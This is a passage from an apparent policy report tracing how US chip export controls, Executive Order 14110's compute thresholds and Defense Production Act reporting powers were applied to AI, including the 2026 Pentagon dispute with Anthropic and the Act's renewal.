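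Buchanan is describing, several years later, a policy he took part in and is proud of. The 2020 article and the date of the controls are easy to check, but his claim that the theory was settled is more doubtful. Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, published by CSET in February 2020, called AI chips "not yet a promising target" for wider controls. Flynn feared that the targeted countries would build their own chip factories unless the United States first restricted chipmaking equipment. In the end the government restricted chips and equipment together. Buchanan himself told ChinaTalk that he would have liked a second try at the technical limits, which officials revised in 2023.

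More importantly, the theory was about China. Its premises were that computing power would decide who led in AI and that the United States and its allies controlled the supply of chips. It did not cover what to do about a dangerous model built in the United States.

Buchanan also said that the administration had hired "probably more than a thousand people" across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build up the government's ability to deal with AI. He was giving a round number from memory, and he did not say how many of them worked on safety. If the number is even roughly right, the government was short of staff before 2023 and filled much of the gap in two years once the White House had made it a priority. He was less satisfied with enforcement of the chip controls. He said the best argument against the controls, which he never heard anybody make, was that the government could not enforce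 them, partly because the Commerce bureau responsible was chronically underfunded. He did not accept the argument, but he would have liked to strengthen enforcement.

### What the chip controls of October 2022 imply

The Commerce Department announced the controls on 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT's release. They restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI and the technology for making them. Nineteen months earlier, Fischer and colleagues had found that the United States "only minimally" controlled GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI training runs. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, was already in force when they wrote. The change since then was that senior officials attached more importance to the chips.

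Officials may have left the tools unused because they didn't see a problem that called for them. When they feared that AI would strengthen China's military, they found an existing power they could use against that danger, and they did so before most voters had heard of chatbots. They did nothing comparable about catastrophic accidents at home because few of them believed such accidents were a real risk.

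The way officials justified the controls supports this reading. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they had talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about very powerful AI. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public conversation from Buchanan's last weeks in office, interviewer Gregory Allen said that China had been using American chips to modernise its nuclear weapons. Buchanan called such facts "kind of all you need". Allen also said that an agency has to state the grounds the law requires but need not list its other reasons. Supporters of chip controls could therefore present them as a response to a problem that everyone involved already accepted, while someone who feared that an American laboratory might lose control of its own model had no such problem to cite.

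But a government that can keep chips out of China could still have no way to stop a company in California from releasing a model. An American developer has lawyers, political allies and the constitutional rights that Baker expected companies to invoke, while a Chinese company has no right to buy American chips and little support in Congress. Chips are also easier to control than models because they are physical goods with few sellers. By Fischer and colleagues' count, only Nvidia and AMD sold advanced discrete GPUs of the kind used in AI in 2021.

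Buchanan gave this reply some support. He told CSIS in December 2024, more than a year after Biden's order, that the government had "very little control over what companies put out in the United States". He said this was because private companies had funded frontier AI, whereas the Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear technology, space and the internet, and so had come to understand and shape them. But the administration had largely chosen to accept this lack of control. Buchanan went on to call private leadership "a wonderful thing", and he recommended the new AI Safety Institute on the ground that nothing it did was binding.

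In 2022, before ChatGPT, the same White House also produced a domestic AI policy, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but its principles were non-binding, unlike the rules on chip sales to China. Officials may have worried more about China than about American models, or they may have found it legally easier to restrict foreign buyers. The chip controls are consistent with both explanations. A memo from 2021 or 2022 showing that officials considered compulsory reporting by American developers, and rejected it because they lacked the authority, would be strong evidence for the second.

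The chip controls refute the broad claim that the American government had no means of acting on advanced AI before ChatGPT. Section 705 is a better test of the narrower claim about developers at home, because it is a power over American companies. Baker had described using it on AI eighteen months before the chip controls, but the White House did not apply it to the developers of the largest models until October 2023. Section 705 only lets the government ask questions, though, so an official alarmed by the answers would have needed another law to act on them.

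## Compute thresholds: what came from export controls and what was new

The computing thresholds in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came partly from export law for clusters but were mostly new for models. The same White House had restricted China's supply of AI chips a year earlier, also using numerical limits on computing. To the extent that the order's thresholds came from export law, the American government already had the tool before ChatGPT and only had to apply it to a new purpose.

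### Export controls limit speed

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. For computers, officials needed a number to separate payroll machines from those used to design warheads, and they relied mainly on speed. By the 1980s they measured it as "processing data rate", in millions of bits per second, and in the 1990s as "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

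Limits on computer speed go out of date quickly. From 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines soon became that fast, and by 2002 the government had raised the limit 27-fold, to 190,000. In 2006 it changed the unit again, to "adjusted peak performance", which weights types of processor differently.

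The rule of 7 October 2022 continues this series. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) even reprints an old entry for microprocessors with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, which any modern phone exceeds. Its new limit for chips had two parts, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

- **Transfer rate.** The chip can exchange data with other chips, apart from volatile memory, at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more in both directions.
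- **Processing.** The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, comes to 4,800 or more.

The rule multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. In the rule's own example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

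Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training large models in 2022, exceeded the limit on processing power by 4 per cent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 16 × 312 = 4,992. Nvidia advertised the links between A100s at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for transfers. The drafters presumably chose both numbers with the A100 in mind. But the rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing the links alone. By March 2023 Nvidia was marketing the H800, which needed no licence, as an alternative to its newest chip, the H100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. The revised limit of 2023 is on performance density, or processing power for the size of the chip. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he would have preferred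 that limit from the start.

The rule also restricted sales of many less powerful items if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough space for 400 racks of the size the rule gives as an example. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second.

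The Bureau of Industry and Security justified these controls largely on grounds that would have been familiar to export officials in 1985, although the units were new. It cited AI, especially its use in military decisions and surveillance, but also the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In 2015 it had already restricted sales to a Chinese military university because it believed the university's Tianhe supercomputers were used in nuclear explosive work.

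### The order counted total work

Executive Order 14110 set three thresholds, which the Federal Register (2023) prints in section 4.2(b). The Commerce Department was to replace them with its own definitions and update those regularly. Until then, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations;
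- any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data centre and the network connecting them ran at over 100 gigabits per second.

The two model thresholds are based on the total computation used in training, which is a different kind of quantity from the speed used in export controls. Only the cluster threshold is based on speed. An exporter can read a chip's speed off a data sheet before shipping it, but can't tell from the chip how long its owner will run it. Limiting chip speed doesn't cap total computation either, because a company whose chips are half as fast as the A100 can do the same training by using roughly twice as many or waiting twice as long.

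The arithmetic shows how far apart the two kinds of limit are. Suppose a company has 10,000 A100s and keeps them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform

312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 10,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and the time they need to reach the order's main threshold is

10²⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 930 days.

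The same cluster would take the following times for other amounts of training compute:

| Training run | Total operations | Time on 10,000 A100s at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The order's threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 22 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | 3 days |
| GPT-4 (2023), by outside estimates | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| The order's main threshold | 10²⁶ | 2½ years |

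Every chip in this imaginary cluster was too powerful to sell to China without a licence, but the cluster has only about 3 per cent of the capacity set as the order's reporting threshold. It would take two and a half years to train a reportable language model, while a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days.

People easily confuse the total number of operations used in training with the number a machine performs per second. ABC News' explainer *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the order's model threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*. The threshold is a total, which a machine running at that speed would reach in one second.

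The cluster threshold does seem to derive from export law. The 2022 rule defined a supercomputer by its "maximum theoretical compute capacity" within a fixed volume, and the order defined a cluster by its "theoretical maximum computing capacity" within a single data centre. Both definitions cover capacity whether or not the owner uses it. The order's drafters borrowed the form but set a much higher threshold. By Nvidia's figures for 64-bit arithmetic, about 5,000 A100s make a supercomputer under the export rule, whereas the order's cluster threshold requires about 320,000. The order also dropped the export rule's adjustment for bit length, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

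### Researchers were already counting operations

The practice of adding up all the operations in a training run came from AI researchers. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on OpenAI's website. They estimated totals for well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work that a machine running at one petaflop per second does in a day, which is about 10²⁰ operations. The order's main threshold is a little over a million petaflop/s-days.

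People first used such totals to forecast progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2018 analysis that used OpenAI's data to estimate that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before it became too expensive. In 2022, other researchers repeated the analysis with more data and estimated 8 to 18 years.

The total became more interesting to policymakers in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They found that a language model's error, L, falls with training compute, C, approximately as

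L ∝ C^(−0.05),

provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. That sounds like a poor return, but the relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could buy a predictable improvement.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this paper was probably the strongest technical signal of that period. He said that it and GPT-3 were enough to convince him and others who later joined the Biden administration that computing power mattered. The chip controls were therefore partly influenced by the same research as the thresholds, which explains the similarity between the two policies better than the idea that one was copied from the other.

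By 2022 there was also a usable method for estimating training compute. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues had assembled a dataset of more than a hundred important AI systems with their training compute. Sevilla and others had explained how to estimate the total, either from a model's design and the amount of training data or from the hardware and the time it ran. Heim and Koessler recommend one of those 2022 methods to regulators. They acknowledge that nobody has standardised the measurement. The Congressional Research Service makes the same complaint and adds that leading research papers often do not report the figure. Heim and Koessler think the choice of method matters little, since the compute behind the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a threshold set at a round power of ten, because an error of 20 per cent would affect very few models.

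As far as the published literature shows, nobody before ChatGPT had proposed attaching a legal duty to a particular total of training compute. Whittlestone and Clark came close in 2021, when they suggested that governments monitor where companies used large amounts of computing power. But the oldest paper in Heim and Koessler's list of those suggesting training compute thresholds is from 2023.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

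The earliest known figure close to the order's came from Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) worried about new cyber and biological weapons for which there were no reliable defences. In his written statement, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ "bit operations", and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

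Two months later, on 22 June, Matheny testified at the House Science Committee hearing recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He asked for the same three kinds of report, with the same figures for chips and parameters, but changed the threshold for a training run to 10²⁶ operations. This was two weeks before the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that mentioned 10²⁶ in a footnote, and four months before Biden signed the order.

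The unusual unit in the April version may come from export controls. The 2022 chip rule multiplied operations by bits. If Matheny's "bit operations" did the same, 10²⁷ of them are about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, or 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. The nearest power of ten to both is 10²⁶, so RAND may have started with the chip rule's unit and then simplified it. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and other explanations, such as a deliberate tightening of the threshold, would also fit.

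A colleague of Matheny's gave a better clue to the purpose of the number. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, proposed to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that security requirements should apply to models "several times larger than any AI system made today". If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10²⁶ is five times as much, so a threshold at that level would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

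RAND also seems to have helped write the order. In a letter to Matheny (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the thresholds. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator is a hostile source who treats the order as part of a campaign of censorship, and overstates the case by claiming that it includes all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott had also suggested that the government could hold back a model it found insufficiently safe, but the order only made developers of large models report on them.

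The letter does not mention 10²⁶, and neither the order nor the RAND testimony explains the figure. No direct evidence has emerged of who chose it for the order or why. The order's cluster threshold is far above RAND's proposals, so someone evidently did further work on the numbers. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so 10,000 of them reach about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's cluster threshold. The much lower threshold for biological models is also unexplained.

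### The argument over compute as a measure

Heim and Koessler call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and, like the law journal article, want regulators to use it only as a first filter. A developer's obligations for a model should then generally depend on tests of the model itself. Precautions can start at a compute threshold, but a regulator should be able to lift them if tests show they are unnecessary.

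The main argument for compute thresholds is timing. Risk estimates and capability tests are better measures, but they come later than a count of compute, and the number of users is unknown until a developer releases the model. Developers also can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because this generally makes the model worse.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if a government dropped thresholds and tested directly for dangerous capabilities, it would have to test every new model. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford that. The article proposes setting the threshold just above the compute of the current generation of models and raising it if the next generation proves harmless.

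The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere. In a July 2024 paper quoted by ABC News, she called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and wrote that there was no clear scientific support for using them as a proxy for risk. She argues that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable. Small, well-trained models have overtaken much larger ones, so a threshold set one year may mean little the next. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and describes existing rules inaccurately.

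This reply works against complaints that a threshold catches harmless models. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to take 10²⁶ operations. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to file some reports but could have continued the work. The reply works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, since the filter misses them. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and would leave those partly to other regulation.

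It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Export officials in the 1990s faced pressure mostly to raise theirs, because faster computers kept becoming ordinary. A training compute threshold might need to fall, because better algorithms produce the same capability from less compute. But it might also need to rise, because more small companies cross it as compute gets cheaper, and regulators may learn that models at that level are harmless. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that on current trends the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, no fixed threshold can exclude small companies and still cover models with dangerous capabilities for long.

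### How the thresholds have fared

In September 2024, nearly a year after Biden signed the order, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached 10²⁶ operations. By outside estimates, the first released model to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The main threshold may therefore not have covered any released language model while it was in force. It could still have had an effect, since companies also had to report training runs that were planned or under way.

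An American company passed the threshold for biological models sooner. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a protein model, and reported that training it took more than 10²⁴ operations, over ten times the threshold.

The cluster threshold became outdated fastest. About 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading clusters already had more than 100,000 AI chips. If growth continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would have two million. Even if those chips were no faster than the H100, that cluster would have twenty times the capacity of the 2023 threshold. The compute used to train models is rising too. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

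More models are crossing the compute threshold, and models below it are also becoming more capable. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, calls the order's approach "a plausible first draft" and gives three reasons it would not last.

The essay begins with gains in model efficiency. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks.

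A count of training operations leaves out the compute that a developer spends after training. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and the model gives better answers when it has more time. The Transformer essay concludes that early versions of o1 would probably have escaped a proposed California law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although the law's sponsors had aimed it at exactly such next-generation models. The essay suggests that regulators could count this later compute too, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. This is "a bit of a fudge", as the essay concedes, and it brings back the testing that a compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

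Reasoning models also weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. They left out the fine-tuning that follows because it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. Developers of reasoning models do much more of their training at that later stage, so excluding it is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

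The essay's last reason is that developers may learn to divide a training run among several data centres. This would defeat only some of the order's provisions. The model threshold counted total operations wherever they took place, so splitting the work would not avoid it. But the cluster threshold covered only machines in a single data centre, as did the order's interim test for which foreign customers' training runs American cloud companies would have to report. A foreign developer could have avoided that test by spreading its work over enough sites, if the technique worked well enough. Transformer doubts that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would risk lying to the government about it. This argument is more persuasive for well-known American companies than for the foreign customers the cloud provision was aimed at.

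These problems make the threshold less useful as a lasting tool, but they do not show that it was unavailable earlier. If anything, they suggest that governments missed the years when it would have worked best. Before reasoning models, a language model's abilities followed its training compute more closely than they do now, and fewer developers could afford large training runs. If a government had required developers in 2021 to report training runs above 10²³ operations, only a small number of companies would have had to report, including OpenAI, the developer of GPT-3.

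### Adapted, with a new unit

The model threshold was adapted, as this report uses the term. It added a new standard to an existing power to demand information from companies, as the 80-milligram limit did for drink-driving law. Export law had no measure of the total operations in a computing task, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order "the first living example" of a compute threshold. But the method was already several years old, and a tool counts as new here only if it had no earlier authority or method. The cluster threshold was also adapted, from a definition the Commerce Department had written a year earlier.

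On the day before ChatGPT's release, published research already contained a way to measure training compute and a general suggestion that governments should monitor it, but no specific threshold. RAND and a few others produced a number within months of taking up the question, which suggests that its absence in 2022 was due more to lack of demand than to any technical obstacle. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put 10²⁶ into a short-lived export rule on AI model weights, so the number moved from AI safety policy into export controls, the opposite of the direction people usually assume.

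## Compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which companies to question, but they need separate legal authority to make those companies answer. Congress had never passed a law requiring AI developers to report their training runs, so Biden's order relied on section 705 of the DPA, which Baker had connected with AI in 2021. Turning that section into a questionnaire for AI companies took five steps, and the government had completed three of them before ChatGPT was released.

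### From the statute to the questionnaire

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in the official text on GovInfo, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony if he considers this "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003, Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Officials who rely on this addition can question an industry without planning to buy from it or subsidise it.

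Before using this power, officials must define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no agency already holds adequate data, according to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine for refusing to answer at $10,000. A fine that size would hardly deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but refusal is also a crime.

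President Obama took the next step in 2012, when he delegated this power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603. The department passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. (The 2012 order is still in use. Trump changed its provisions on energy in September 2026, as reported in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).)

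The third step was Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs industry surveys and, among other things, keeps companies' answers confidential. The bureau also had standing approval from the White House budget office for surveys of this kind. Without such approval, the Paperwork Reduction Act bars the government from penalising anyone who ignores a federal questionnaire.

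All this was in place when Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. In Section 4.2, he told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were developing large models or intended to, and from anyone with a large computing cluster. On 26 January 2024, 88 days later, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, according to its 11 September proposed rule that would make the reports regular (Federal Register, 2024).

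The proposed rule would have amended the old survey regulation, Part 702. It would have added one section, 702.7, and listed Biden's order alongside the DPA and the 2012 order as a legal authority. The bureau also intended to keep using its existing budget office approval.

### What companies had to disclose

Under Biden's order, a company developing a large model had to give the government information on:

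- training under way or planned, including how the company protected the process from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer;
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about activities that raised national security concerns.

The owner of a large cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power.

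The bureau was particularly interested in four kinds of red-team result: whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could use software tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy itself. But neither the order nor the proposed rule required companies to run these tests, so a company that had not tested for self-replication could report that it had not.

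The rule would have worked in two stages. Each quarter, a company with a training run or cluster above the thresholds would have emailed the bureau a list of all such work planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, with seven days for any follow-up questions. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

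The first stage was based only on size. Developers had to send an email about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they thought the model dangerous. The rule counted fine-tuning as training, although Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to exclude it, and it covered universities and other non-commercial groups as well as firms. But the bureau estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that answering would take the new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

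### How this differed from earlier surveys

The bureau's ordinary surveys are about production. When the Defense Department, NASA or another agency asks for a study of an industry it depends on, the bureau questions firms in that industry to find out, among other things, where manufacturing capacity is shrinking. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the bureau announced a survey of industrial 3D printing. According to Newsroom America, it covers about 500 manufacturers and aims to identify what makes it slow and expensive to qualify printed parts for defence use.

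| | Ordinary industry survey | AI reporting as proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Firms across an industry, about 500 in the 3D printing survey | Up to 15 companies |
| How often | When an agency wants a study | Every quarter |
| Main questions | Staff, suppliers, finances, production, research, investment, competitive outlook | Training runs, clusters, model weights, security |
| Future plans | Covered by questions on investment and outlook | Specific training runs and clusters in the next six months |
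| Safety tests | Not a standard question | Red-team results and the safeguards that followed |

The AI survey of January 2024 was closer to the bureau's normal work than the rule proposed after it. Officials identified the relevant companies and sent them compulsory questions, as they had done in other industries. The proposed rule would have required companies to report regularly instead of answering a single survey. Its new section was headed "Special requirements for on-going reporting", which suggests that the drafters knew they were departing from the bureau's usual practice.

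Asking about plans was less new, since a manufacturer describing its investments also reveals something about its future. But an AI company would have had to be more precise, disclosing a particular training run up to six months before starting it. That information is commercially sensitive in an industry where rivals watch each other's releases.

The questions about safety tests were the most unusual, because they were partly about whether the product might help someone attack the country. A typical survey is meant to find out whether American firms can make enough of something the armed forces need. The safety questions were also the main reason to doubt that the DPA covered the order.

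### Did the order exceed the statute?

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that it did. She was a law student at Yale, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. She accepted that section 705 is worded broadly and would give the president considerable discretion to demand reports. But the information has to serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA, whose purpose, in her view, is to ensure that goods and services are available for national defence.

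Mehra supported this with a history of the Act. Truman and Eisenhower used it for military contracts and minerals, Ford for the Alaska pipeline, and Trump and Biden for vaccines. She thought recent presidents had already stretched it too far, for example when Biden used it to speed up baby formula production. She argued that AI was not in short supply, and that the order's concerns about bias, fraud and displaced workers had no clear connection with defence. She expected a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless it clearly did so.

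The Commerce Department had made its own case four months earlier, in the proposed rule. It pointed out that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software were already using AI, and argued that they would need the most advanced models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, it said, how many American companies were building such models, in case it had to encourage more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable one inside a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The defence industry also had to prepare for hostile governments or terrorists using the same models to develop weapons.

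The department has the better case for most of its questions under the text of section 705. Mehra's history covers the parts of the Act that presidents use to direct and fund production. It leaves out the surveys for which section 705 is normally used, and the 2003 sentence allows the government to study an industry's capabilities without first finding a shortage. Her complaint that the order sought "abstract knowledge" is odd, because section 705 is a power to obtain information. The statute also doesn't limit the president to a single questionnaire, since it lets him require "reports" and do so by regulation.

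Mehra also took the purposes she criticised from the opening parts of the order, which set out Biden's aims for AI policy as a whole. The reporting duties concerned training, weights, security and tests. Discriminatory outputs appear in the rule's definition of red-teaming, but only as one example of a flaw testers might find. She objected that the order dealt with dangers that had not yet materialised, but the DPA's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness, which is always about events that have not happened.

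Her argument about cost is not convincing either. She wrote that dollar figures were not readily available, but the department had published its estimate of 5,000 hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, that comes to $5 million a year for the whole industry. She also warned of delayed products, but the proposed rule did not make companies wait for the bureau's permission before releasing a model.

Her argument about motive is stronger. Biden's order was a safety policy, and parts of the department's justification read as though lawyers had started with the questions and then looked for a way to justify them under the Act. For example, the department said that information about dangerous capabilities, including self-replication, would help it decide "whether investments in the defense industrial base are needed". That is a roundabout reason for asking whether a model can copy itself. Oddly, the department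 quoted only the first sentence of the statute's definition of national defence. The second sentence adds critical infrastructure protection, which would have been a more natural reason for asking about models that can carry out cyberattacks.

Mehra suggested that courts would look for a clear connection, or nexus, between an order and the purposes of the Act. She took this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision on an order by President Clinton about government procurement. The department could probably have shown this connection for questions about reliability and security, because the armed forces buy these models or products that contain them. The connection is weaker for questions about what a terrorist might do with a model that the Pentagon never uses.

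But her own account implies that a president could have met her objection, and demanded much of the same information, by describing the purpose differently. She thought courts would probably defer to President Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defence against foreign adversaries. She even suggested that he could order developers to test and train their models to counter cyberattacks, which is considerably more than Biden asked of them.

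### Revocation, and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided the question and before the Commerce Department had finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The bureau did collect answers to its January 2024 survey, but the public has not seen them because section 705 forbids the government to publish such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence.

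The DPA came back into AI policy a year later, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. At a meeting with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said he would do so unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these restrictions in its contract, but in January Hegseth had directed that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

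The following day Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined what the Act allows. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which compels companies to supply things, whereas Biden had used only the information power in Title VII. He called this "an enormous escalation". Title I contains three powers of increasing strength:

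- **Priority.** The government can have its orders filled before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.
- **Compelled contracts.** The government can require a company to accept an order. Lawyers disagree about whether this extends to products the company does not normally make.
- **Allocation.** The government can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. It rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but, as Baker found, has hardly used the power since.

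Whether these powers would have helped Hegseth depended on what he wanted. He might have demanded the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone, and a Commerce Department regulation generally lets companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Charlie Bullock, who had previously analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad language on allocation slightly favoured the government.

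Alternatively, Hegseth might have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to express values it rejected, in violation of the First Amendment. Rozenshtein compared such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the DPA.

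Rozenshtein did not discuss another possible obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can use Title I only after finding that a material is both scarce and critical to defence. A company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for, so it would be easier to argue that the chips are scarce than that the model is.

The dispute makes it harder to argue that the DPA had nothing to do with AI before Congress legislated. Rozenshtein thought Biden's use of the Act would make it more difficult for Anthropic to claim that the law did not cover AI at all. In 2021 Fischer and colleagues saw little reason for the government to use Title I on AI. Five years later a defence secretary found a reason, but it was to loosen the restrictions on a model rather than add to them. Title I is mainly a way to obtain things for national defence, and if a president tried to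 use it to make a company hold a model back, the legal uncertainty would be at least as great as it is for Claude.

Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough. Baker had made the same point about the Act in general, saying that officials can sometimes get what they want in a conversation because both sides know the power exists.

### The Act's renewal in 2026

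Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October 2025, for the first time since 1991, until a stopgap spending law revived them in November (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Section 705 is less vulnerable to such lapses than the rest of the Act because its text preserves the president's power to demand information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect.

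The new expiry date was 30 September 2026. In August the Senate drafted another stopgap, and a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The version that reached the House, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), still had a division for such extensions. On 8 October the government offered up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), so the Act was evidently in use after September. The Act therefore appears to run until 11 December 2026.

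Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The act would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. It would also allow the president to use Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, which would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out.

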